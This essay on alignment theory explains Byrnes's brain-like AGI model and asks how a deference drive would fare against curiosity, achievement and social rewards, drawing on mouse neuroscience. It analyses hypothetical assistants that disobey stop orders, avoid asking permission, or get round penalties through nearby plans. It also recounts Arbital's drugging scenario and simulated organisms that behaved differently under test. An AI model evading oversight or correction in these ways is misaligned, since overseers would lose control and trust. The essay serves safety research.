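# Conflicts between a deference drive and other innate rewards in brain-like learning

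## How a brain-like learner gets its motives

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (brain-like AGI) is a hypothetical AI that would learn by the same general method as the human brain. It would start out knowing almost nothing, build a model of the world from experience, and come to want things because a fixed set of built-in rewards had made them seem good. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has spent several years working out how such a system would acquire its motives, mainly in an online series that he revised heavily at the start of 2026. In the notice of that revision, *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he writes that programmers will be able to put any reward function they like in the source code, but nobody yet knows which one would make the system care whether people live or die.

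One possible innate reward is a deference drive, which would make the system want to accept correction, pauses and refusals from the people who oversee it. It would operate alongside other rewards. A system without curiosity might never learn much, and a system with no drive to achieve anything might do no useful work. A designer may also want the system to care how people feel and what they think of it. These rewards will eventually favour different actions, and what happens then depends on how a reward becomes a motive. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so the evidence on how rewards become motives in such a system is theory, with some support from experiments on people, mice, songbirds and flies.

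### Two subsystems

The model in *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) is based on a division between the parts of the brain that learn their content and the parts that have it from birth. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts with random settings, and its signals are useless until it learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It holds evolved reactions specified in the genome, such as goosebumps in the cold or alarm at the edge of a drop. Some of these reactions move the body directly, while others send signals that direct what the Learning Subsystem learns. The main such signal is reward.

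Byrnes argues that squirrels and people turn out so differently because their innate rewards differ, even though their cortices run broadly similar learning algorithms. A squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, while a human's rewards being well regarded by other people, among many other things. An AI programmer could also choose a system's innate rewards, including ones that no animal has ever had.

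The Steering Subsystem has no direct access to anything the Learning Subsystem has learned. For example, a mouse has a brainstem circuit that makes it flee when a dark shape expands overhead, as a diving bird's would. Evolution could not have made this reflex depend on the mouse's visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons, if any, will come to represent birds. The Steering Subsystem therefore needs its own sensory processing, which for vision happens in the superior colliculus, a separate and mostly innate structure. This works for birds and precipices, but not for debt, popularity or a supervisor's wishes, which the brain represents only as learned concepts in the Learning Subsystem.

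### How a thought becomes an act

In Byrnes's model, a thought is whatever the cortex is doing at a given moment, such as recalling a face, humming, or planning to stand up. The Thought Generator, or planner, proposes thoughts one after another, and a large set of Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, evaluates each one. Each assessor is a learned predictor that forecasts one particular signal of the Steering Subsystem. One forecasts a sweet taste, another tears, another a release of stress hormone. Together, the forecasts form a kind of scorecard for the thought. The hypothalamus's fixed circuitry can't process a plan to visit a bakery directly, but it can use a high forecast for sweetness.

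The Steering Subsystem uses the scorecard and its own senses to compute a single number for the whole thought, called its valence. Byrnes (2023), in the introduction to his *Valence series*, compares this signal to the switch that steers a swimming bacterium, which keeps going while conditions improve and tumbles into a random new direction when they get worse. When valence is positive, the thought stays and grows stronger, and if it contains a plan to move, the body moves. When valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and the planner produces another, partly at random. The brain therefore usually chooses between two plans by considering them one after the other and keeping the better one.

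Valence belongs to thoughts rather than actions, which matters for deference. Someone with mixed feelings about going to the gym may be attracted by the thought of keeping a resolution and repelled by the thought of a cold, smelly room, although both are thoughts of the same trip. Likewise, "stopping because the overseer asked" and "abandoning the experiment" could describe the same act but have opposite valence. Byrnes adds that thoughts have parts, and he explains brainstorming as the brain trying to replace a thought's unattractive parts while keeping the attractive ones.

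The other feature is nearly a matter of definition. As Byrnes uses "valence", people do something only when the thought of doing it has positive valence, even if its only appeal is getting it over with. The act itself can be unpleasant. Someone who dislikes climbing the stairs may still climb them to fetch a sweater, because the thought of climbing includes getting the sweater. A deference drive of this kind therefore cannot veto an action. It raises the valence of some thoughts and lowers that of others, and valence is a single number that every other drive also feeds into.

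### Reward and learned value

Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) distinguishes rewards, innate drives and desires, which people conflate in everyday speech. A reward is a signal inside the brain, so cheese is not a reward, though eating it causes several. An innate drive is a fixed circuit that produces such signals. A desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward arrived and now seems good in itself, as world peace or a nap may. The designer writes only the rewards, and desires form during the system's life.

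The link between the two is a prediction. Reward is what a fixed rule issues now, in response to what is happening now. Learned value is an estimate of the reward still to come. The standard way to learn such an estimate is temporal-difference learning, whose basic step is

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

V is the current estimate of future reward, r is the reward that arrives on the next step, and V′ is the estimate after that step. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner expected and what it now has reason to expect. The arrow means the result replaces the old V.

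Suppose a system reads a message from its overseer, then accepts the correction in it and receives a reward of 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let both value estimates start at zero. The first time, the estimate for reading stays at zero because the estimate for the next step, accepting, is still zero. Accepting then brings the reward, and its estimate rises to 0.5. The second time, the estimate for reading rises to 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225, even though reading itself has never been rewarded. After many repetitions, the estimates settle at 0.9 for reading and 1 for accepting, so the message has become attractive because it leads to a reward.

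Under the same rule, if the designer then removed the reward, one more acceptance would lower the second estimate from 1 to 0.5, and further occasions would lower both towards zero. Byrnes makes the general point that a desire lasts only while it matches some stable pattern in the reward function, because a brain-like system never stops learning. A designer therefore cannot train deference in at the start, switch the reward off, and count on the habit to stay.

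There is good evidence that brains do something like this. According to an essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk, the responses of some dopamine neurons closely track reward-prediction errors. But Byrnes thinks the brain's version differs from textbook temporal-difference learning in ways that matter for deference. The textbook version passes value backwards one short step at a time, which would make it hopeless for planning a holiday a month ahead. People manage because the concept "I'm going on holiday" is active both when they book and when they arrive, so a single experience can link the two moments. A concept such as "I am going along with what the overseer wants" could link moments in the same way, so a few rewarded corrections might affect many later plans.

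Valence also mixes the two quantities that the equation separates. The Steering Subsystem sets the valence itself when it has its own evidence, as with pain or a taste, and otherwise mostly passes along the learned guess. Someone halfway up the stairs to get the sweater is acting on that guess. A deferential system would spend most of its time between corrections, when its behavior would depend on what it had learned to expect.

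### The deference drive and the problem of writing it

In the revised *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a Steering Subsystem into three groups: things a general intelligence needs to work at all, the other drives of an ordinary human, and everything else a programmer might think of. His examples of the last group include a drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants. He warns that no one knows how to implement this drive.

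The obstacle is the same as for the mouse's genome. "The overseer was obeyed" is a learned concept. In a mature system, it would presumably be spread over many adjustable values in the world-model, and nobody writing the reward code could have predicted where. This is part of a wider problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem, which is how abstract symbols come to connect with the things they stand for. Here, the designers have to attach a fixed reward to a concept that does not exist yet.

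The obvious workaround is to reward a stand-in event that simple code can detect. The code might issue reward when the overseer sends a stop command and the process halts within a second, or when an edit to the system's goals goes through without interference. It could also respond to expressed approval, such as a button press, a smile or a message of thanks. Neither stand-in fully captures deference. A rule that rewards accepted corrections gives no reward when the overseer hasn't noticed anything to correct, and a rule that rewards expressed approval reinforces flattery as well as obedience.

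Byrnes gives a simpler example of a reward that cannot detect everything it is meant to cover. A large spider nearby is bad for an animal whether or not the animal can see it. The genome can build a detector for a visible spider but not for a hidden one, which the animal knows about only by inference. If reward came from the detector alone, the animal would soon learn to avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. A deference drive has the same difficulty, because the code can register an objection that the overseer makes but not one that they would make if they knew what was happening.

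His proposed solution for brains is to let learned predictors feed into the reward. A Thought Assessor that has learned to forecast the alarm at a visible spider will also respond, more weakly, to the thought of a hidden one, since the two thoughts overlap. The Steering Subsystem uses that forecast to issue a real punishment, so the animal keeps avoiding spiders it cannot see. The same mechanism lets a person feel a jolt of reward an hour after a conversation, on realising that a confusing remark was a compliment. The essay in Asterisk describes a similar process for laughter. An infant's innate circuit responds to mild danger in a safe setting, such as tickling, and over the years the assessor for laughter learns to recognise more abstract versions of that mixture, until even a pun can trigger it. A deference drive might grow in the same way from a handful of detectable events, but part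 of the reward would then be learned, and would be only as stable as that learning.

Unlike evolution, programmers could in principle pause the system, find the part of its world-model that encodes obedience, and connect the reward to it. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* lists four reasons for Byrnes's doubts about relying on this. Some learned content may be impossible to describe, like a good salesman's instincts. The world-model has millions of entries, it keeps changing as the system runs, and a careful firm that stops to re-examine it may lose to a careless one that doesn't. The number of entries is less of a problem here than for interpretability in general, because a deference reward needs only one concept. Change is more of a problem, because the part connected to the reward may come to represent something slightly different as the system learns.

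### The rival drives

Curiosity is the innate drive with the strongest case for inclusion alongside deference. Machine-learning researchers found that game-playing programs needed something like it to make progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, and *Two subsystems* lists it among the things a general intelligence probably needs to develop. Byrnes thinks it is useful mainly early in learning. A mature system that wants to invent a better solar cell will seek out surprises because it has learned that they help. By then the designer could probably switch off the innate drive, but the system would still seek out surprises. It might also still resent (in whatever sense applies) an order to leave a question alone, because obeying could hinder its work on the solar cell. Curiosity alone may lead a system to study patterns in clouds and ignore people altogether,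 so Byrnes expects designers to add a drive to attend to human speech and activity.

Achievement is a looser category. Byrnes does not describe a single human drive by that name, but his list of rewards that programmers might invent includes one for designing a better solar cell and another for raising a company's bank balance. He expects firms whose AIs have such desires to outcompete firms whose AIs lack them, because a system gets difficult things done largely by wanting them done. These desires, which he calls consequentialist because they concern how the world ends up, give a system a reason to dislike interruption whatever its goal is.

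Byrnes believes the social drives come from one circuit in the human hypothalamus and brainstem. He divides its output into four rewards, based on whether you see the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you. Two of the rewards concern enemies, one for seeing them suffer and one for provoking them, and it is hard to see why a designer would want either.

Sympathy Reward is pleasure when friends and admired people seem to be doing well, and displeasure when they seem to be suffering. A designer might include it so that the system has some reason to protect people even when nobody has thought to instruct it to. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes points out that the reward depends on how people seem to be doing, so an agent can escape the displeasure by looking elsewhere or by finding a reason to think the sufferer is really fine. The reward can also motivate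 an agent to help people against their will. Byrnes gives the example of slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink, which would have some appeal to a purely sympathetic agent. A system with both this drive and a deference drive could refuse its overseer's order for the overseer's own good.

Approval Reward is positive when a person's friends and people they admire think well of them, and negative when those people think badly of them. Byrnes attributes much of human social life to it, including the wish for credit, the fear of blame, the following of norms, and pride, which comes from approval that people merely imagine. It is the human drive closest to deference, and a designer might well try to build deference out of it. But the two differ, because people win approval for brilliant results as well as for compliance, and from audiences other than the person in charge. In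 the antidepressant case, Byrnes describes Approval Reward as conflicting with Sympathy Reward and usually outweighing it.

### What other researchers accept and dispute

This account is Byrnes's synthesis, and he presents much of it as his own belief, not as the consensus of neuroscience. The Asterisk essay broadly supports the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details", and the evidence it cites is indirect. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly where one would expect complexity if those regions held many specific instincts. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified hypothalamic circuits in mice that make isolation aversive and company attractive. Flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, which feed different compartments of their learning centre. In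 young songbirds, dopamine neurons fire according to how closely a note matches the tutor's song, so reward there depends on a comparison with something the bird has learned. Of these findings, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that matters most for deference, that learned content can shape reward. None of the studies tests whether Thought Assessors tie human social concepts to particular hypothalamic signals.

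Researchers disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch, as Byrnes assumes. In his survey of the field, he counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and others in the connectionist tradition as likely allies, and most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, as opponents. If the opponents are right and people are born with some concepts, it was easier for evolution to attach rewards to social life than Byrnes supposes. But that wouldn't help an engineer whose system does learn from scratch. Byrnes expects AI developers to end up with brain-like designs, while many in AI expect large language models to suffice. If they do, his model has little to offer AI safety, as the essay in Asterisk acknowledges.

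Many researchers besides Byrnes think that all motives compete on a single measure. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, writing about people and other animals, reports growing agreement among scientists who study emotion that valence is the common currency of intuitive decisions. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) describes people imagining each alternative, responding to it with feeling, and generally choosing the one that ranks highest, unless an existing goal stands in the way. In his account, valence also drives learning, much as in the equation above. An outcome that feels better than expected raises the value of outcomes of that kind. His main amendment is that "common scale" may be a better term than "common currency", because the brain networks for positive and negative valence are largely distinct. Good and bad can therefore be weighed against each other without lying on one line through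 zero. If a brain-like AGI followed that pattern, a strong pull to obey and a strong pull to carry on would both remain in the system, whereas a single number would show only the small difference between them.

Carruthers mainly asks what valence means. Some theorists take it to be a command about one's own experience, "more of this" or "less of this". He argues that it represents the value of the thing itself, and warns that if the command theory is right and valence underlies every decision, people decide everything for the sake of their own experiences. A system whose deference drive worked this way would comply to get the experience that compliance brings, and would not otherwise care whether it had really obeyed anyone.

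In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, the psychologist Amitai Shenhav goes further than Carruthers and drops the separate, "cold" estimate of value. He proposes that feeling is the only value that drives action. Every state a person can bring to mind, whether remembered, current or imagined, has its own feeling, and behaviour moves towards the states expected to feel better. Unlike Byrnes's single signal, these feelings vary along several dimensions, and a person can hold several at once "or in rapid alternation". Rapid alternation is roughly what Byrnes thinks is happening when someone seems to feel two ways about the same thing, so the two views are closer on this point. Shenhav also makes the strength of a feeling depend on how vivid, near and likely its object seems. Such a system would give much more weight to an overseer typing "stop" than to the same person's probable objection to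 something planned for next month, even with the deference drive set at the same strength.

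## How clashes between deference and other drives are settled

Suppose a brain-like research assistant is halfway through an experiment when its overseer tells it to stop the run and wait for review. Its planner proposes Plan A, to carry on, and Plan B, to stop and wait. This table gives illustrative scores for how three drives might respond to each plan.

| Drive | Plan A: carry on | Plan B: stop and wait |
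|---|---|---|
| Deference | −8 | +3 |
| Curiosity | +5 | −2 |
| Achievement | +2 | −1 |
| Total | −1 | 0 |

Deference favours Plan B by eleven points, while curiosity and achievement together favour Plan A by ten, so Plan B wins by one. This is a sharp conflict, meaning that deference and its rivals strongly favour opposite plans and nearly cancel. Without curiosity, Plan A would total −6 and Plan B +2, and the assistant would stop easily. With slightly more curiosity (+7 instead of +5 for Plan A), it would carry on, even though its deference drive would be no weaker.

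A total of zero is also awkward in Byrnes's model, where a plan needs positive valence to go ahead. The planner would probably keep proposing alternatives, such as finishing the current measurement first or asking for a quicker review. Some might score well on the deference assessor without satisfying the overseer.

### Whether the scores add up

The table treats the drives' contributions as additive. Byrnes proposes something close to this in *Valence & Normativity*, the second essay of his series on valence, where he describes the valence of a thought as roughly the weighted average of the valences of its parts. The weights depend on what you are paying attention to. For example, the thought of a teddy bear on your bed combines your feelings about that bear with your feelings about fuzzy things in general.

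The scores in the table therefore depend on how the assistant is thinking about the order. Suppose the overseer's message has scrolled off the screen, and deference now counts for three-quarters as much as before. Plan A then totals +1 (−6 + 5 + 2) and Plan B totals −0.75 (2.25 − 2 − 1), so the assistant carries on, although nobody has changed its drives.

This additive rule has apparent counterexamples. For example, someone who hates a political movement may enjoy the thought of fighting it, and the more they hate it, the more they enjoy the thought. If valence simply added up, the movement's negative valence would make the thought less pleasant. Byrnes answers that "the movement as the target of my anger" is a separate concept with positive valence. Some readers have objected that this is an after-the-fact repair, and that he gives no reason to expect a suitable concept to exist every time.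 He conceded that he had not justified the claim, but thought a weaker version, in which valence is approximately additive in some circumstances, would be enough for the rest of his theory.

He rewrote the passage in June 2026, and it now applies the additive rule only to the learned guess about valence. When an innate drive overrides that guess, the result depends on how that drive works, which he suggests is why the thought of an enemy's defeat is pleasant. If he is right, the table best describes the periods between corrections. The additive rule is least reliable when the overseer objects, because the deference circuit would then respond directly, and its effect would depend on what the designer had written. It might add a fixed penalty to Plan A or override every other consideration.

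Shenhav doubts that the brain needs a total. In his account, feelings can influence actions directly and simultaneously, and the outcome depends on their strength and salience. He also predicts that people will have trouble thinking of regret as the small margin between the option they chose and the next best one, and that the full value of each option will affect their judgement. An assistant with this psychology could stop after a very close decision and still be strongly drawn to the abandoned run, because curiosity and achievement had together given it a score of +7.

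### How learning changes the next clash

The outcome of one clash affects the learner's motives in the next. Suppose the assistant has to ask permission before each new run. Asking earns +3 from the deference drive, but the overseer reliably refuses, and each refusal costs 4 in lost discovery and progress. Let the learner already expect that loss, and let α be 0.1 and γ be 1 in the temporal-difference rule. Each request then moves the learned value of asking a tenth of the way towards 3 − 4 = −1. If the value starts at zero, then after n requests it is

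V = −(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This gives −0.1 after one request, about −0.65 after ten and about −0.88 after twenty. The learner has come to dislike asking, even though the deference drive still produces +3 every time.

That dislike need not lead to open disobedience. If starting a run without permission carries a penalty of 8, the assistant may still ask whenever it has no other option. But it has a reason to shift towards work that doesn't require permission.

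The result depends heavily on how often the overseer refuses. If refusals come with probability p and approvals bring no loss, the value of asking settles around 3 − 4p, which is negative only when the overseer refuses more than three-quarters of requests. An overseer who sometimes says yes could therefore sustain the habit of asking. Asking also remains slightly attractive, at 3 − 2.8 = +0.2, if every request is refused but the loss comes late enough for γ to reduce its weight to 0.7. Once asking has become unpleasant, though, the planner tends to stop considering it, and the assistant may never discover that the overseer has started approving more requests.

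Learning can also happen without any new outside event. Byrnes argues that when someone flips back and forth between two views of the same act, the valence of each spreads to the other. In his gym example, keeping the resolution might gradually become less appealing, and the cold room a little less off-putting. Suppose the assistant alternates between "stopping because the overseer asked", at +3, and "abandoning the experiment", at −2. With α at 0.1, one update in each direction would move them to +2.5 and −1.5. Later rewards could restore the original values. Until then, deference would be less appealing even if the assistant had obeyed every order, though abandoning an experiment would also be easier.

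So far, the learner has had a single estimate for the value of asking. It could instead keep a separate estimate for each drive, with +3 for deference and −4 for the others. While the drives stay at the same strength, both arrangements give the same total of −1. They differ when a drive changes. Suppose the assistant's drive for results falls by half, so that a refusal now counts as −2. A learner with separate estimates can halve the −4 immediately and work out that asking is worth +1. A learner with one merged estimate has to discover this by asking. After the twenty refusals above, it would need six more requests to bring the estimate back above zero, and it would have little inclination to make them while the estimate is negative.

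Byrnes's model has elements of both arrangements, since it combines a single learned guess about valence with the separate forecasts of the Thought Assessors.

### Curiosity, achievement and the social drives

Curiosity clashes with deference mainly over timing. Continuing an experiment brings a discovery sooner than waiting for review. Suppose each hour of delay reduces the value of a future reward by a tenth. A discovery worth 5 now would be worth 4.5 if the review took an hour, but only about 0.4 if it took a day. The same order to wait could therefore cause anything from a mild clash to a sharp one, depending on how quickly the overseer responds.

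Curiosity is also fairly easy to redirect. An assistant that has to wait can study something else, so a pause may be less of a loss than the table indicates. A permanent ban on one question is harder to offset if that question interests the assistant most, and a faster review would not help.

Achievement depends more on how close the assistant is to finishing. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed that motivation grows as an animal approaches its goal, after researchers saw animals speed up near the end of a maze they had learned. Shenhav notes that researchers have since extended this "goal gradient" to people, over short and long periods. If Plan A's achievement score in the example rose from +2 to above +3 near the end of the run, Plan A would overtake Plan B even if nothing else changed. An assistant that obeys a stop order at the halfway point might therefore ignore the same order an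 hour before the finish.

Achievement also differs from curiosity in that a specific goal has no ready substitute. A short pause might reduce the achievement reward very little, since the assistant could return to the goal afterwards, but a cancellation would eliminate it. In a test of deference, easy compliance with pauses would therefore be weak evidence of how the system would respond to a cancellation.

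The social drives can favor either plan. If the assistant admires its overseer, Approval Reward may add, say, 2 points to Plan B, which then wins easily. If it cares more about the opinion of an outside scientist who is eager for the results, the same drive favors Plan A. Sympathy Reward can also work against the order. If patients are waiting for a treatment that depends on the experiment, sympathy might take 3 points from Plan B, leaving it at −3 against Plan A's −1. The assistant would then disobey out of concern for other people, and a designer might find it hard to say which drive was at fault.

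Humans have no single set of drive strengths for a designer to copy. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes suggests that nearly everyone has the same kinds of innate drive, but in considerably different relative strengths. For example, the wish to be liked is acute in some people and mild in others. He thinks these differences matter a great deal in moral decisions, which often require weighing one intuition against another.

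### Acting against one's own wishes

A system might sincerely want to defer and still fail to do it. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes explains it without supposing that a "true self" is fighting an outside urge. His example is a person in bed who wants to get up but also enjoys the soft pillow, so the thought "myself getting out of bed" and the feel of the pillow both have positive valence. Each thought prompts planning towards its own goal while it is in mind. When thinking about getting up, the person might strike a bargain with themselves, such as a coffee at the station. When thinking about the pillow, they come up with reasons why five more minutes would do no harm. They switch between the two thoughts, and may end up either getting up or staying in bed.

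Thoughts of getting up are about oneself, whereas the feel of the pillow is not. Byrnes argues that the most sophisticated planning needs thoughts about oneself, because a good plan has to allow for one's own future moods. Someone trying to quit smoking might consider driving to a friend's house, where the smell of smoke would weaken their resolve. But this plan makes them think of themselves as a smoker, which they dislike, so they drop it. They might still get a cigarette through a quick plan that never raises that thought. People therefore tend to plan at length and with care for desires they are glad to have, and more briefly and simply for unwelcome ones.

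The same difference could matter for deference. If the assistant likes seeing itself as a system that stops when told, curiosity might cause only small lapses, such as letting one more measurement finish. If it prefers to see itself as a scientist who never gives up, the urge to obey becomes unwelcome, and it puts its best planning into continuing the experiment. Two assistants with identical scores in the table could therefore behave very differently over the following week.

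Byrnes explains willpower as holding one thought at the centre of attention so firmly that competing thoughts cannot get in. He suggests that this often fails because humans have an innate drive against controlling their own attention. Such a drive would make evolutionary sense because the stray thoughts that concentration blocks are sometimes useful. This is a hypothesis, and he knows of no experiment that has tested for the drive. An engineer could leave the drive out, but that wouldn't necessarily favour deference, because it would help the assistant keep "finish the run" in mind as much as "stop when told".

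His account also gives a reason to be cautious about what a system says it values. When people state a goal aloud, they are thinking partly about how they will look to the listener, so self-image affects what they say more than what they later do, even when they are sincere. An assistant might sincerely say that it values deference and still keep going the next time it is told to stop.

### What competing drives do in mice

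There are no experiments on a deference drive, but neuroscientists have studied how older drives compete, mostly in mice. Much of this work uses AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that become active when an animal needs food. Researchers can switch these cells on to make a well-fed mouse eat as if it were hungry, then see what happens to its other drives.

Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger-driven motivational state competition*, tested hunger against other motives in mice. Hunger suppressed thirst, anxiety-related behaviour, innate fear and social contact, but often only when food was within reach. A mouse's behaviour therefore depended on what it could get as well as on how hungry it was. The AgRP neurons responded both when food appeared and when a mouse investigated another mouse.

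Alhadeff, Su and colleagues (2018) found in *A Neural Circuit for the Suppression of Pain by a Competing Need State* that hunger reduced mice's responses to inflammatory pain, the lasting kind that follows an injury, but not to sudden pain. They traced the effect to AgRP neurons that connect to the parabrachial nucleus, a relay for pain signals in the hindbrain. Activating this pathway alone blocked the response to inflammatory pain as effectively as hunger or painkillers did.

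Some evidence suggests the same effect occurs in people. In *Heightened eating drive and visual food stimuli attenuate central nociceptive processing*, Wright, Li and colleagues (2014) gave painful laser pulses to 14 healthy volunteers in two sessions, one after an overnight fast and the other after a large breakfast. The volunteers' first pain ratings were lower when they were hungry, but the difference was temporary. The study was small and did not test whether more complex motives, such as achievement, can dull one another in the same way.

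The pain results show that hunger weakens the pain itself, as well as adding a large positive number to the plan of looking for food. The worked example leaves out this kind of interaction because it treats the drives as separate contributions to a sum. If curiosity could weaken deference in the same way, an exciting experiment might shrink Plan A's penalty from −8 to −4. Plan A would then total +3 and win easily. The assistant would show no sign of a difficult choice, so a designer who monitored it for sharp conflicts could miss the problem.

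However, hunger doesn't always come first. In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021) activated a pain-sensitive pathway in mice, which then ate less often and were less willing to work for food. De Araujo Salgado, Li and colleagues found in *Toggling between food-seeking and self-preservation behaviors via hypothalamic response networks* that the threat of predators suppressed the hunger neurons. Hungry mice have also put contact with the opposite sex ahead of food, according to Technology Networks. The Transmitter reports that mice that are both hungry and thirsty tend to alternate between the two needs. A strong drive may therefore sometimes guide behavior for a while without completely overriding the other.

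The order in which two drives become active can also decide the outcome. Jikomes and colleagues trained mice to perform a task for food, then put them in an arena under threat of shocks. Well-fed mice went back to working for food if the researchers had started stimulating their hunger neurons earlier, in the home cage, but not if the stimulation started in the arena. By analogy, an assistant already absorbed in an experiment might respond less to a stop order than one that had received the same order before starting. Hunger and fear are very different from curiosity and deference, so this is only a possibility, but a designer could test it by varying when the order arrives.

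### Innate circuits or learned values

These studies raise the question of where a clash is settled. The competition might take place among fixed innate circuits, before learned values can affect the outcome, or among the values the animal has learned to attach to its options. For a deference drive, the answer would help determine how much of the outcome a designer could control directly.

J. Nicholas Betley, the senior researcher on the hunger and pain study, told Medical Xpress (2018) that drives compete in a hierarchy "before something like pain is even perceived". The pain circuit's location supports his view, since the parabrachial nucleus is in the hindbrain, well below the cortex. Later research described in Penn Today found that fear can reduce lasting pain through the same nucleus, and one of the researchers called the mechanism a "built-in override switch". On this view, clashes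 between drives are partly settled before the animal considers its options.

But innate circuits also respond to things an animal has learned. In *Hypothalamic POMC Neurons Gate the Fear‐Feeding Trade‐Off*, Miralpeix, Eraso‐Pichot and colleagues (2026) taught fasted mice to associate a cue with danger. When they then activated POMC neurons, which are part of the innate hypothalamic circuitry that helps control feeding, the mice ate less during the learned threat.

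The preprint *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (2026) adds detail on how the two levels interact. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues activated AgRP neurons in mice while measuring dopamine in a part of the brain involved in motivation. Activating the neurons did not by itself raise overall dopamine levels, but it made the dopamine response much larger than usual when food appeared. With an unfamiliar chocolate-flavoured pellet, the response was modest at first and grew substantially after the mice had experience of the food. The innate drive seems to have amplified a value that the animals first had to learn.

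The preprint also suggests a mechanism for this amplification. In recordings from 31 cells in 12 mice, activating the hunger neurons cut the rate of inhibitory signals reaching dopamine cells by 53 per cent. The dopamine cells were then easier to excite when food appeared. This is closer to scaling up one kind of reward than to adding a fixed bonus to every plan that involves food. It also resembles the learner with separate estimates, which can adjust to a change in one drive without relearning the value of everything.

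Hunger may also weaken other rewards. Activating the neurons reduced the dopamine response to cocaine. It also appeared to reduce the response to a plastic tube, but this effect was not statistically significant. Bacharach and colleagues report a reduction for non-food rewards in their results section, but describe those responses as unchanged in their discussion. The evidence that hunger increases the value of food is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowers the value of other rewards.

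Silencing dopamine cells for the first five minutes after food appeared made the mice eat less over the next half hour, but silencing the same cells from the tenth to the fifteenth minute had no effect. This fits the finding by Jikomes and colleagues that a drive has more influence when it becomes active early.

The evidence suggests that clashes involving bodily needs are settled at both the innate and the learned level. Innate circuits can weaken a rival signal before it reaches the rest of the brain and can also change how much a learned value counts. A deference drive would be harder to fit into the innate level, because the body can measure hunger directly, whereas simple code can detect only proxies for obedience. A designer could write a rule that makes a typed "stop" reduce the curiosity reward, much as hunger reduces lasting pain. Without such a message, deference would depend on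 what the assistant had learned about its overseer and whether that learned value was strong enough to compete with the others.

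## The view that rival drives wear deference down

Some AI safety researchers expect a capable system's other motives to eventually override deference, even if its designers manage to build a deference drive. They worry mainly that the system will keep wanting certain results and finding ways to get them that its deference doesn't rule out, rather than that it will openly refuse. The case for this view consists almost entirely of arguments and hypothetical scenarios. Most of these concern honesty, rules or good conduct in general, so applying them to a deference drive takes an extra step.

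### Blocked plans and their neighbours

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI safety, calls one version of the problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a system that rates plan X highest. Its programmers dislike X, so they add a penalty that they think covers X and everything like it. But whatever made X attractive is still there, so the system's next choice may well be the plan most similar to X that the penalty misses.

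The entry's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files and tells jokes. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a large penalty for that. It then turns to cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the official schedule, it plans research into a new one. When they penalise all forcible drugging by the AI, it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying humans to do it, then advertising heroin to volunteers. After one more penalty, it goes back to helping people take out the rubbish. It seems to behave well until it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, when it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore poor evidence that the patch has worked.

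Arbital lists three preconditions. The system must choose plans by their results, or by some similar search. It must operate in a domain too complicated for the programmers to list every relevant alternative, unlike noughts and crosses, where they could check each square. And it must lack an exact definition of what the programmers value, unlike a chess program, which has an exact test for checkmate.

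The research assistant from the earlier example seems to meet all three. Curiosity and achievement together gave 7 points for continuing the experiment. If the designer raised the penalty for ignoring a stop order from 8 to 20, the assistant would stop that run easily. But any other plan that produced the data would still earn the same 7 points, such as sending the protocol to another laboratory or registering the rest of the run as a new experiment.

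As real evidence, the entry cites people and firms that respond to a new law by switching to something that barely complies with its wording. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* also reports a case from simulated evolution. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. His program paused after each mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Eventually, organisms evolved that recognised the test environment, stopped replicating there, and resumed once released.

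Evolution does not plan, so this kind of evasion needs only a search and a gap in the rule. However, Ofria's organisms had no motive to respect the purpose of his limit, and a firm looking for a tax dodge may have none either. Neither case shows what would happen in a system that also had a motive to comply.

In the comments on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise one thing and then patch it with improvised penalties, because the design is obviously hopeless. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano's preferred alternatives would also turn out to maximise something once someone worked out the details. For a brain-like AGI, Christiano's objection is reassuring only if the deference drive is more than a patch. A penalty for ignoring stop orders, added to strong rewards for results, would closely resemble the design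 that both men reject.

### Gradual drift in the overseer's standards

Byrnes considers a slower version of the problem in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), where he argues with himself through two characters, a pessimist and an optimist. They discuss a system that has both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. The pessimist fears that its desire for people to feel good will eventually defeat its desire to follow norms. A system that wanted a universe of uniform bliss, but also wanted to respect society's norms, might reach its goal as the norms themselves gradually changed, and it wouldn't have to intend that change. The pessimist points out that human culture has drifted as people followed local incentives with very little forethought.

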